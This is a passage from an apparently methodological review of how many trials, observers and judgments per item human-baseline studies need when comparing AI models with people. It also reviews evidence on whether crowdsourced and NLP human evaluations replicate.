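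Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found signs of this effect. Blurring the images before showing them to a model raised its average κ with people from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with an average of 0.43 between people. It also reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's. Several other models reached their highest κ when their accuracy was close to the human level. Wolff and colleagues argue that blurring works because it resembles what the eye does to a briefly shown image, and the best blur did match measurements of human vision. The closer match in accuracy and the resemblance to human vision may both explain the higher κ, but κ alone can't separate them.

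Klein and colleagues also show that when people get exactly half the items right, κ rises in proportion to the copying probability, whatever the model's accuracy. They therefore recommend choosing items that people get right half the time. But because people lose motivation on tasks that are too hard, they advise aiming for about 75% in practice, and never above 90%. At 75%, κ again depends somewhat on the model's accuracy.

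### How many trials error consistency needs

Before Klein and colleagues' paper, researchers usually reported κ without a confidence interval. Klein and colleagues compute one with the bootstrap. From a list of, say, 400 items with both respondents' results, a computer draws 400 items at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates κ. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the values form the interval. To plan a study, researchers can use the copying model to simulate results with a chosen κ and chosen accuracies. The spread of the κ estimates shows how many trials the study needs.

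In one set of simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the confidence interval for κ was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap between people and models that an influential earlier study reported. A standard large-sample formula for κ gives similar widths.

| Trials | Width of 95% interval, both 75% accurate | Width of 95% interval, both 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
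| 400 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 trials per respondent. High accuracy widens the confidence interval for κ because κ measures whether two respondents make errors on the same items, and accurate respondents make few errors to compare. At 90% accuracy, each makes only 40 errors in 400 trials. With few trials and very high accuracy, estimates of κ are also too low, because some simulated respondents make no errors and their κ is 0.

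Geirhos and colleagues' original experiments followed this advice for some images but not others. Ten observers each judged 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, but only 160 outline drawings and 160 silhouettes. Average κ between people was 0.33 for the mixed images, 0.32 for the outlines and 0.48 for the silhouettes. For the mixed images and the outlines, κ between people and the 16 neural networks was close to zero. These figures are averages over many pairs, so they are less noisy than a single pair's κ, and a gap of 0.3 is large enough to detect despite considerable noise.

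### The benchmarks reanalysed

Klein and colleagues applied the bootstrap to model-vs-human, a benchmark published in 2021 that compares 52 neural networks with people on distorted images. It has 17 kinds of distortion, most at several strengths, with 160 to 640 images in each condition and typically four to six observers per experiment. A model's score is its κ with each observer, averaged over observers, then over strengths, then over distortions. Klein and colleagues recomputed the full score for each bootstrap sample.

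The benchmark's main finding, that people were more consistent with one another than models were with people, held up. The ranking of the models was much less certain, because every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours. Klein and colleagues also compared the original ranking with the rankings from 10,000 bootstrap samples, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap. The average τ was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. The ranking can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but it can't show that the tenth model is more human-like than the eleventh.

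Klein and colleagues also examined Brain-Score, which ranks neural networks by how closely they resemble the brain and includes error consistency with the same human data. Brain-Score doesn't store models' answers to individual images, so they simulated answers with the copying model. They first had to undo the benchmark's division of each κ by the human-to-human value and guess each model's accuracy from the range that its κ allowed. The top model stayed first, but any of the other nine in the top ten could have been second.

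Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are indistinguishable. Both models were evaluated with the same images and the same people, so some of the noise would cancel in a direct comparison, and a test on the difference might distinguish a few neighbouring models. However, the bootstrap that Klein and colleagues describe resamples trials but not observers, so its intervals probably leave out the error that comes from having only four to six people.

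Researchers still use these small datasets to judge the newest models. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) scored 45 models on 80 silhouettes that ten observers had classified years earlier. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the observers, but only four had a κ as high as the average between observers. The interval for the best of these, Claude Opus 4.6, included the human value, which Athreya and Malladi describe as parity. With 80 trials, the interval for a single pair of respondents is more than 0.4 wide. Averaging over ten observers narrows it, but all ten judged the same 80 images, so the result could change with another set. The comparison can show that most models err differently from people, but it is too imprecise to rank the top four.

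A study can also collect too few responses per image. In *LAION-C* (2025), a newer set of distorted images, each participant saw different images, so every image has only one human response. The researchers could compare models with people, and found κ between 0.15 and 0.45, but they couldn't measure how consistent people are with one another.

### Practice and fatigue

The variance formula assumes that a person's 200th trial measures the same thing as the first. That assumption failed badly in the card-choosing experiment, where people chose the worse decks for about the first 20 trials but had learned to prefer the better ones by the last 40. Baker and colleagues recalculated power with the trials in their original order. Power was high at first, because people were reliably choosing badly. It fell to nearly zero at around 60 trials, as the average passed through chance, and rose to 80%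 again by about 80 trials. Adding trials reduced power for part of the experiment because the early and late trials measured different behaviour.

Practice and fatigue would also change a human baseline. If participants average 80% on their first 100 questions and 70% on the next 100 because they are tired, their overall score of 75% reflects a 200-question session, and researchers have to report the session length with the score. Ince, Kay and Schyns also note that one person may not be able to complete enough trials on tasks that depend on novelty or learning. For example, a participant can attempt an ARC puzzle as a new problem only once.

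Fatigue can also create false agreement. If everyone sees the images in the same order and gets careless towards the end, people will make errors on the same late images, and κ will rise for a reason unrelated to how they see. Shuffling the order separately for each participant, as Geirhos and colleagues recommend, removes this false agreement, but the careless errors remain as noise and lower κ.

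These problems are probably worse online. At four seconds per image, 1,000 trials take a little over an hour, which a paid volunteer in a laboratory may manage with breaks. Kang and colleagues gave each online participant 240 items, about a quarter of the recommended number. For exam questions that take a minute each, 1,000 trials would take almost 17 hours. Researchers could split the work into several sessions, but some participants wouldn't return, and those who did might be unusually diligent. Klein and colleagues' advice suits quick visual judgments much better than the longer tasks that benchmarks for language models often use.

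### Whom a few observers represent

Smith and Little answer the objection that three laboratory members can't represent people in general. They argue that psychologists rarely define their populations precisely, so the average estimated from a large sample often doesn't describe any particular population. They would rather establish how a process works in individuals and study the differences between people separately. They also see small and large designs as ends of a continuum, and say many researchers may do best somewhere in between.

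This argument is good for studies of how vision works but weaker for human baselines, which are meant to describe a population. In the example with 2,000 trials, testing ten people gives a 95% interval of about 7.5 points either side of the average, while testing a hundred gives about 2.8. If the ten are colleagues of the researchers, they may also be better at the task than most people.

Using only a few observers is easier to defend when measuring error consistency, because two people with different accuracies may still find the same images hard. But with four observers, each person belongs to three of the six pairs, so one careless person lowers half of the values in the human-to-human average. A low human average makes models look closer to human than they are. With ten observers, one person affects only a fifth of the pairs. A laboratory can often spot a careless observer, because lapses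 that would go unnoticed in 20 trials show up over hundreds.

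## The case for more judgments on each item

In Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, ten observers each judged 1,280 images, which produced 12,800 responses but only ten judgments of each image. Most AI benchmarks have fewer judgments per item, usually one to five according to Korn and Welty's *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), and researchers normally keep only the most common answer. A comment that three out of five people call toxic therefore gets the same label as one that all five call toxic.

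Collecting only a few judgments on each item may lose little when a question has a correct answer, but it loses more when people really disagree. Suppose 60% of people would call a comment toxic. The majority of a five-person panel would call it non-toxic 32% of the time, and the majority of a 25-person panel would still do so 15% of the time. A model that disagrees with the label might therefore agree with the label a different panel would have given.

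### How reliability grows

Reliability, which earlier described the scores of people, also applies to items. Here it is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from stable differences between items. Let r be the reliability of a single judgment. Averaging k judgments leaves the differences between items as they were and divides the noise variance by k, so the reliability of the average is r / (r + (1 − r)/k). Rearranged, this is the Spearman-Brown formula:

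R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If single judgments have a reliability of 0.3, five of them give 1.5/2.2, or 0.68.

| Judgments per item | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

R is also the expected correlation between the average ratings of two separate groups of k people. With r = 0.3 and five judgments per item, the averages from two such groups would correlate at only 0.68. Reaching a reliability of 0.90 takes 9(1 − r)/r judgments per item, a number that depends heavily on r, which researchers have to measure.

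Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIBE*, studied judgments about word meaning. They recruited 921 people on Prolific, who rated from 0 to 6 how strongly a property applies to a word, such as how much motion "bus" suggests. Some people saw the word alone, while others saw it in a sentence that weakened the property (the bus parked at a station) or strengthened it (the bus speeding down a highway). Each of the 969 items received about 12 ratings.

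| Condition | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of eight | Ratings needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 0.40 | 0.84 | 14 |
| Weakening sentence | 0.27 | 0.74 | 25 |
| Strengthening sentence | 0.24 | 0.72 | 29 |

Reaching 0.90 in all three conditions would have taken about 22,000 ratings, nearly twice as many as the study collected, and roughly 1,700 people at the same workload. Fewer ratings can be enough to judge how close a model comes overall, as when Kolling and colleagues compared their model with the average of eight ratings and corrected for the noise ceiling. Finding the particular words the model gets wrong requires more ratings, because the correction can't identify them.

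These figures also depend on the choice of items. Kolling and colleagues deliberately picked words with low, middling and high ratings on each property. If they had used only words with similar ratings, there would have been less real variation to detect, and the same people would have looked less reliable.

Fewer judgments may be enough when people are marking something visible. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) simulated 2 to 18 people annotating images, and agreement improved little beyond six to eight people. Agreement was also lower when the annotators followed different conventions, and recruiting more people from the same mix wouldn't resolve that.

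### Dividing a fixed budget

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much extra judgments per item improve reliability, but on a fixed budget, collecting more judgments per item means rating fewer items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) examines how best to balance the two. Its title contrasts one judgment on each of many items (the forest) with many judgments on each of a few (the tree).

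They worked with a simulator, because trying every division on real people would have cost far more than they could afford. They first fitted it to real judgments:

- The Toxicity dataset has 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters.
- DICES has 350 chatbot conversations, which 123 people rated for safety.
- D3code has 4,554 items that 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness.
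- Jobs has 2,000 tweets about work with five raters each. Pandita and colleagues used two of its questions, one with five possible answers and one with twelve.

For each dataset, the simulator draws N items, K human answers to each, and answers from two models. Model A's answers follow the same distribution as people's, while the simulator corrupts model B's answers by a set amount. It then scores both models against the human answers and tests whether A's lead is larger than chance would produce. Because B is worse, a good design should give a significant result. Pandita and colleagues tried total budgets (N × K) from 100 to 50,000 judgments, with K from 1 to 500.

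They scored the models in several ways, including accuracy and total variation. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. Total variation compares the whole spread of answers. For each item, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the share of people and the share of model responses choosing each option, so 0 means identical spreads. The table gives the smallest budget that produced a significant result with fairly heavy corruption of model B, and the value of K that gave the clearest result at that budget.

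| Dataset | Possible answers | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: judgments per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: judgments per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2 | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2 | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, first question | 5 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, second question | 12 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

On every dataset, at least one measure needed no more than 1,000 judgments, and the smallest budgets almost always had more than ten judgments per item. Korn and Welty conclude that one, three or five raters are often too few. For accuracy, however, the table mostly supports the old practice of using so few. The exception is the question with twelve answers, where votes scatter and it takes many raters to find the most common answer. In simulated datasets with uneven answers, the best number of judgments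 per item for accuracy also rose with the number of options, from 1 with two options to 10 with five and 80 with twelve.

The case for large panels is also weaker if the goal is to estimate the gap between the models instead of detecting it. At the same budgets, the confidence interval for total variation was narrowest with one to eight judgments per item in all five rows. Pandita and colleagues also have not tested their recommendations on newly collected data.

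### Why the measure decides

Accuracy reduces each item to right or wrong. If most people agree on an item, one or two judgments are usually enough to identify the majority answer, and it is better to collect further judgments on other items. Extra judgments can also hide a real difference between models. In the simulator, the models also answer each item K times, and with enough repetitions a corrupted model's most common answer is usually the same as the perfect model's.

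Pandita and colleagues show this for the Toxicity data with 2,500 judgments. The table gives how often the better model came out ahead.

| Judgments per item | Items | Ahead on accuracy | Ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 50 | 50 | 48% | 80% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

With ten items and 250 judgments each, the two models probably often tie on accuracy. The first row is the same for both measures because, with one judgment per item, total variation can only be 0 or 1, so its average is one minus accuracy. The last column is weaker evidence for collecting many judgments per item than it looks, since the better model came out ahead about as often with 250 judgments per item as with one.

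Having many judges per item matters more when a study measures how far a model is from people. Suppose 60% of people would call a comment toxic. Model A gives that answer 60% of the time and model B 90% of the time, so their true distances from people are 0 and 0.30. The split among five judges would be off by 17 points on average. Model A would then appear to be 0.17 away from people and model B 0.32, so the gap between them would be half its true size. The gap would be 0.22 with 25 judges and 0.26 with 100. Adding comments wouldn't help, because distances can't be negative and so the errors on different comments don't cancel.

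The number of judgments needed per item depends on how disagreement is measured. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on subsets of a language dataset with 100 judgments per item. About ten judgments per item gave most of the possible improvement in matching the spread of answers, but the models needed 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagree about. The study concerns training data, so these numbers may not apply to evaluation.

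Other work favours more items. Riley and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, asked how often a repeated study would rank systems in the same order. One rating on each of n documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of n/2. This is compatible with findings that favour more judgments per item. The study had only three ratings per item, so it provides little evidence about panels of 20, and researchers can rank systems without knowing how much opinions vary on any one document. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) likewise treats the right allocation as dependent on what researchers want to estimate.

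In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) propose scoring a model against one rater at a time and averaging the scores, instead of recruiting more people to settle a majority label. On the comment that 60% of people call toxic, a model that answers "toxic" would score 60% on average, whether two people or 200 had judged it. A majority label gives the model either full marks or none, and accuracy against majority labels tends to rise with the size of the panel. With the averaged score, no model can reach 100% where people disagree, so a raw score means little without a human comparison. For that comparison, Resnick and colleagues find the smallest number of people whose combined judgment does as well as the model. Kolling and colleagues found in a similar calculation that their model agreed with the human average about as well as the average of three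 to five people would.

### When the same people judge many items

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, ran a related simulation for ratings on a scale. Their main measure was the distance between a model's average rating and the human average on each item. Five to ten judgments per item were not enough to show which model was better. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 per item, or 25,000 in total, and they found that using a fixed budget for fewer items, with as many as 100 judgments each, could help. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human ratings, it was better to add items than judgments per item, because small changes in the ratings rarely change which model is closer.

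A budget of 25,000 is 25 times the 1,000 in *Forest vs Tree*, probably in large part because Homan and colleagues looked for subtler differences between models. Researchers comparing two strong models will probably need a budget closer to 25,000.

Like Lee's formula, both simulations treat every judgment as independent, although one person usually judges many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They made the same kind of comparison between a perfect and a corrupted model, but resampled real judgments instead of fitting a distribution to them. Because all 123 people in DICES rated all 350 conversations, the researchers could draw a person and keep that person's judgments together across items. They compared this with drawing judgments separately for each item, which ignores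 who made them.

Ignoring the raters' identities made the evidence look stronger than it was. With 5,000 judgments, ignoring identity gave a p-value of 0.019 for the difference in accuracy, and tracking it gave 0.045. When the metric was average distance from the human ratings, tracking identity raised the best number of judgments per item from 40 to 100. When the weaker model was corrupted less, 25,000 judgments were enough for a significant difference in accuracy if identity was ignored, but even 50,000 were not enough if it was tracked.

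The Toxicity dataset has a more common structure, in which the same five people rate a batch of 20 comments. Taking the batches into account raised the number of judgments needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the exact numbers, because the simulation has to imitate a panel of 20 by drawing the same five people repeatedly, and it can't produce an opinion that none of them held.

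### Items are a sample too

Suppose a test has ten questions, and the share of people who get each one right has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across the questions. Another ten questions of the same kind would be easier or harder on average. The standard error from the choice of questions is 20/√10, or about 6 points, however many people take the test.

If P people all answer the same I items, the earlier formula for people and trials gains a term for items:

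variance of the average = σ_p²/P + σ_i²/I + σ_e²/(P × I).

Here σ_p is the spread of people's ability, σ_i is the spread of the items' difficulty, and σ_e is the remaining variation in a single answer. If people average 75% on a test, with σ_p = 10 points and σ_i = 20 points, σ_e is about 37 points.

| People | Items | Total judgments | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 8.0 |
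| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.3 |

If 100 people instead each answered a different set of ten questions from a pool of 1,000, the standard error would be only 1.7 points for the same 1,000 judgments. This design estimates the average score very well, but it provides almost no information about any particular question because each one gets a single judgment.

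With 100 people and ten questions, an ordinary confidence interval ignores the choice of questions and implies a standard error of 1.5 points. If the claim is about questions of this kind in general, the true figure is 6.5. Clark (1973) called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Psychologists were testing people on a handful of words and generalising to the whole language, but their statistics allowed only for the sampling of people. Forster and Dickinson later simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for the sampling of only people or only words found false effects at least ten times as often as they should have.

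The problem extends beyond words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) give the example of a study of how people respond to faces from two ethnic groups. The findings should generalise to other faces as well as other participants. Likewise, when an AI benchmark's makers describe it as a test of chart reading or common sense, its results should generalise to other items that test the same ability.

Small item samples also limit what a study can detect. In *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) show that with a fixed set of items, adding participants typically raises power only to a maximum below 100%, which can be quite low. Suppose a study tests whether people do better on questions with diagrams than on questions without, using ten of each. With the same 20-point standard deviation in difficulty, the standard error of the difference can't fall below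 8.9 points. A true difference of 10 points would then reach significance only about a fifth of the time, even with a million participants. The rule of 16 divided by d squared applies to items here. Since 10 points is half a standard deviation of item difficulty, the study needs about 64 questions of each kind, as well as many participants.

A small number of items is less of a problem when people and a model answer the same ones, because questions that are hard for people are often hard for the model too, so some of the variation in difficulty cancels out in the comparison. The model's advantage still varies from item to item. If a model beats people by 30 points on some questions and loses by 20 on others, a study needs many questions to estimate its average lead reliably.

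### Modelling people and items together

Researchers can allow for both samples with a mixed-effects model that has crossed effects for people and items. "Crossed" means that each person answers many items and many people answer each item. In the simplest version, the score of person p on item i is

y = μ + a_p + b_i + e,

where μ is the overall average, a_p is how much better or worse than average the person is, b_i is how much easier or harder the item is, and e is what is left over. The software estimates how much a_p and b_i vary and uses both when it computes the uncertainty in μ. For a comparison of two conditions, researchers add the effect of the condition and usually let it vary between people and between items. Right-or-wrong answers need a version that models the probability of a correct answer.

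A simulation can show in advance whether a design is big enough. The tutorial *Simulate data with crossed random factors* uses the example of people classifying, as fast as they can, the emotions on faces from their own group or another. It generates data with known values for every effect, fits the model, and checks that the model recovers those values. Repeating this with different numbers of people and faces gives the power of each design.

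Researchers rarely draw items at random. They write them, balance them and throw out bad ones, so treating the result as a random sample is partly a fiction. A claim that a model beats people on one fixed list of questions doesn't depend on that assumption. Most claims are broader, though, and for those some allowance for the choice of items is better than none. Westfall, Judd and Kenny, in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, therefore advise anyone repeating a study to use new items as well as new people, and often more items than the original.

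In *Forest vs Tree*, the best designs for total variation put the whole budget into one to eight items, with many judgments on each. They succeed in the simulator because it corrupts model B by the same process on every item, so almost any few items will show that B is worse. These designs have a serious problem with real models, whose strengths and weaknesses vary by topic in ways that eight comments can't represent.

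A moderate design loses much less precision. In each viewing condition, Kang and colleagues could have collected 25 judgments on 240 items instead of about six on 960. If a single judgment had a reliability of 0.3, this would have raised the reliability of each item's average from 0.72 to 0.91. With a 20-point spread in difficulty, the error from the choice of items would have grown from about 0.6 points to 1.3. The change would be worthwhile for a study of which images people find hard, but not for a study of average accuracy.

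## Whether crowdsourced results replicate

More participants, more trials and more judgments per item make a study more precise, but a precise result can still fail to replicate when another team repeats the study with new people. Until recently, researchers had little systematic evidence on how often this happens with online experiments, because the large replication projects had mostly repeated laboratory experiments.

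### Repeating 26 Mechanical Turk experiments

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, searched *PNAS* for social science experiments run on Mechanical Turk and published between 2015 and 2018. They found 41 that they could repeat and took one statistically significant result from each.

Holzmeister and colleagues repeated 26 of the 41 studies, chosen using a decision market in which 162 social scientists bet on whether each result would replicate. The final price of each bet served as a forecast. The team announced beforehand that it would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two at random from the rest. Because any study might be chosen, traders had a reason to bet honestly on all of them.

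The replications also ran on Mechanical Turk and used the original rules for including and excluding participants. The original authors had a chance to comment on the plans beforehand. Holzmeister and colleagues set the sample sizes to give 90% power to detect an effect two-thirds as large as the original, and never used a smaller sample than the original study. The replications averaged 1,018 participants, compared with 292 in the original studies.

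Fourteen of the 26 results (54%) replicated, meaning that the new study found a significant effect in the same direction. The average effect size in the replications was d = 0.25, compared with 0.56 in the original studies.

| Studies repeated | Average forecast | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| 12 with the highest prices | 87% | 10 |
| 12 with the lowest prices | 30% | 4 |
| 2 at random | 63% | 0 |

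Other definitions of a successful replication gave rates between 54% and 62%. Under one of them, a study replicated if the new effect fell within the range predicted from the original study. Fifteen of the 26 studies met this definition, but switching to it changed the outcome for nine. Small original studies meet it more easily, because an imprecise result is compatible with almost any new one. The overall rate of about half is therefore more robust to the choice of definition than the outcome for any single study.

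With only 26 studies, the 95% confidence interval for the replication rate runs from 33% to 73%. Holzmeister and colleagues tested one result per paper, so the other results may replicate more or less often, and all the papers come from one prestigious journal. They also took most of the studies from the extremes of the market's forecasts, which probably makes the market look more accurate than it would be for ordinary studies and leaves the middle nearly untested. The average forecast for the 17 studies in the middle was about 57%. If forecasts there are as accurate as at the extremes, repeating all 41 studies would still have given a replication rate of a little over half. Both studies chosen at random from the middle failed to replicate, but two studies are too few to contradict this estimate.

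Earlier projects, which mainly repeated laboratory experiments, found replication rates of 36% in psychology, 61% in economics and 62% in a mixed set of social science studies. Their average effects were 49% to 59% of the original size, compared with 45% for the online experiments. Online experiments therefore don't look much less replicable than laboratory ones, at least with careful screening. Holzmeister and colleagues checked participants' internet addresses before admitting them, and turned away 29% of those who accepted the task. They warn against extending their results to studies without a similar check.

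### Planning from a published effect

Suppose researchers plan a new two-group experiment and take the published average of 0.56 as their expected effect. They need about 50 people per group by the rule of 16 divided by d squared. If the true effect is 0.25, they need about 245 per group, and with 50 they would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

The average of 0.25 combines 14 successful replications, in which the effects were 70% of their original size, with 12 failures, in which they were 3%. Together with the overall averages, these ratios imply that the replication effects averaged about 0.46 for the successes and about 0.01 for the failures.

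| Assumed effect | d | People per group for 80% power | Power with 50 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published average | 0.56 | 50 | 80% |
| Average of the 14 successes | 0.46 | 75 | 63% |
| Two-thirds of the published average | 0.38 | 112 | 47% |
| Average of all 26 replications | 0.25 | 245 | 24% |

Planning for 75 people per group assumes that the effect is real, which researchers don't know beforehand, so 245 is safer. If there is no effect, a study with 245 per group will usually show that any difference is small, because its 95% interval extends only about 0.18 either side of the estimate. With 50 people per group, the interval extends 0.39, so researchers could conclude little from a null result.

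These numbers are for differences between experimental conditions. Selection for significance matters less for a human baseline, because researchers usually publish it whatever its value. A baseline can still fail to replicate, as the published human score on V* did when Kang and colleagues reran some of its questions.

### Repeating human evaluations of language systems

Researchers in natural language processing often ask people to rate a system's output and use the ratings to check automatic metrics and other models. ReproHum, a UK-funded project, aimed to learn what makes such evaluations reproducible by having several laboratories repeat published ones. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) explains why that plan failed.

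They began with 177 papers published between 2018 and 2022 in a leading conference and its journal. They excluded papers without a new human evaluation, and evaluations that needed specialists such as doctors or would cost more than about $2,000 to repeat. Public information alone was enough to repeat fewer than 5% of the remaining 116, so they wrote to the authors for the missing details.

| Stage | Papers left |
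|---|---|
| Search results | 177 |
| Suitable for repeating | 116 |
| Authors replied | 45 |
| Authors supplied enough information to proceed | 20 |
| All required details clear | 15 |

The last row accounts for 13% of the suitable papers. When authors replied but couldn't help, it was most often because they had left their position, usually as a graduate student, and hadn't kept the files. Some worked at companies that would not release the information.

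Belz and colleagues then chose six experiments from the surviving papers and found flaws in five. Some published scores were wrong and made systems look better or worse than they were. A programming error left items in a fixed order when the researchers meant to shuffle them. One team gave improvised attention checks to only some participants and barred those who failed from continuing, but kept their earlier work. Another used a preferred participant's judgments instead of an average.

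Repeating a flawed study exactly would reproduce its flaws, and correcting them would make it a different study. ReproHum's researchers therefore now standardise and correct an evaluation, have two laboratories run it, and compare the two new results with each other. This can show whether a method gives stable results, but it no longer tests whether the original finding was right.

A companion paper, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), checked the 5% estimate on 20 randomly chosen papers. Only one had made public both the outputs participants judged and the interface they used. The companion paper also collected results from earlier repeats, mostly from shared tasks in which research groups rerun published evaluations. In five of these repeats, Belz and colleagues could compare how the original and new participants ranked the systems.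 Across the 13 comparisons, the order was the same in three and completely reversed in three, and none of the five repeats preserved every ranking.

Scores were more stable when the task was simple. When people had only to decide which of two stances a text took, the standard deviation of the original and repeated scores was about 6% of their average. For most other tasks, such as rating clarity or grammar, it was between 12% and 39%.

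The changed rankings don't show that the original rankings were wrong. Two equally good systems will swap order in about half of all repeats, and some of these evaluations used only three raters. One repeat also used five raters instead of three and a ten-point rating scale instead of a five-point one. But if a repeat can reverse the order so easily, a single evaluation of this size is poor evidence that one system is better than another.

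The shared tasks have continued as ReproNLP, which held the fifth round of the series in 2025. ReproHum's partner laboratories have been repeating a selected set of evaluations.

### What researchers report about annotators

Reporting has improved since 2018, but slowly. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025, which contained 2,667 annotation tasks. They used a language model to extract what each paper reported. On a test set of 41 papers, the model agreed with the final human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other.

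The papers usually covered the basics, giving a recruitment method for 90% of the tasks, the annotators' expertise for 87% and the number of items for 86%. They gave the annotators' language proficiency for only 24% and described any training for 19%. These rates probably overstate how much papers usually report, because the audit searched for papers that mention annotation in their title or abstract. Belz and colleagues couldn't tell what kind of people had taken part in the studies for 37 of the 116 papers in their 2023 sample.

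Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of applicable details that the paper reported. Tasks that built datasets scored consistently higher than tasks that evaluated models throughout the period. Papers more often omitted details of recruitment, pay, training and quality control for model evaluations, although their main claims may rest on those evaluations. The audit provides less evidence about human baselines because tasks that measured human performance, a separate category, were too rare to include in the comparison over time.

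Reporting scores had been rising steadily before 2022, when the field's main conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotators. Scores rose slightly that year, then improved more slowly than before the checklist. The audit found no sign of a large immediate gain, though it can't show what would have happened without the checklist.

Mei and colleagues found similar gaps in the 284 papers on long texts they reviewed. Only about half included guidelines for the human judges or a justification for what they judged. Human evaluation also seems to be becoming rarer. In their wider collection, about 61% of papers on long texts used it in 2023, compared with 43% in 2025. Researchers increasingly use human judgments to check whether a language model can do the judging, so an unreliable human study can cause errors in every later study that relies on the model.

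### What STREAM asks of a human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is more specific than a general checklist. It provides criteria for grading AI developers' reports on chemical and biological evaluations, with separate requirements for minimum and full credit on each item.

| Part of the baseline | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | Recruitment method and any likely bias |
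| Scores | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing these statistics, and differences between the human test and the model's |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources, such as internet access | Incentives, time actually spent on a typical question, and any problems |

The developer has to include all this in its own report, even if another organisation ran the baseline. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison.

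STREAM grades how well a study is reported, not the quality of the study itself. Its sample text, which would earn full credit, describes an imaginary baseline of 15 experts who average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. With an interval this wide, a model that scored 70% could be better than the average expert or only equal. The standard recommends power calculations but doesn't require them. Its checklist also doesn't ask for the participants' individual responses or the interface they used, which are the kind of files that Belz and colleagues had most trouble obtaining.

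Model scores need the same care as human results. *Evaluation Cards* applied its reporting format to more than 100,000 published AI results. About 96% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt template. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

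### Why results fail to replicate

Low power, flexible analysis, poor reporting and changes in the panels could each explain why so many results fail to replicate, but they would produce different patterns of failures.

The 26 effects look more like a mixture of real effects and effects close to zero than like real effects that were all exaggerated by low power. Low power does make the significant results of small studies too large. If every true effect were 45% of its published size, replications with Holzmeister and colleagues' sample sizes would succeed about 59% of the time, close to the actual 54%. But the failed replications would still show effects averaging about a quarter of the original size, and they actually averaged 3%. Low power also explains too little of the exaggeration. A typical original study had about 200 participants. With two equal groups and a true effect of 0.25,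 the significant results of such studies would average about 0.4, not the published 0.56.

Flexible analysis can produce false findings. Researchers may try several outcomes, subgroups or exclusion rules and report only the one that gives a significant result. If there is no real effect, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result. Testing unlikely ideas also produces false findings, even when the analysis is honest. If one idea in ten is true and power is 50%, a hundred studies will produce, on average, five true findings and between four and five false ones. To separate these causes, researchers could compare replication rates for preregistered and other studies of similar size on similar topics. They could also rerun the original data through every reasonable analysis, since a result that appears in only a few of them is probably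 a product of the analysis choices.

Poor reporting prevents others from repeating a study exactly. It probably caused few of the failed Mechanical Turk replications, because the original authors helped with the plans. Holzmeister and colleagues did find one published result that they couldn't reproduce from its data, and the authors acknowledged a reporting error. In evaluations of language systems, missing details could matter much more. A direct test would have one laboratory repeat a study from the paper alone and another from the authors' files. If only the second recovered the original result, poor reporting would explain why the first did not.

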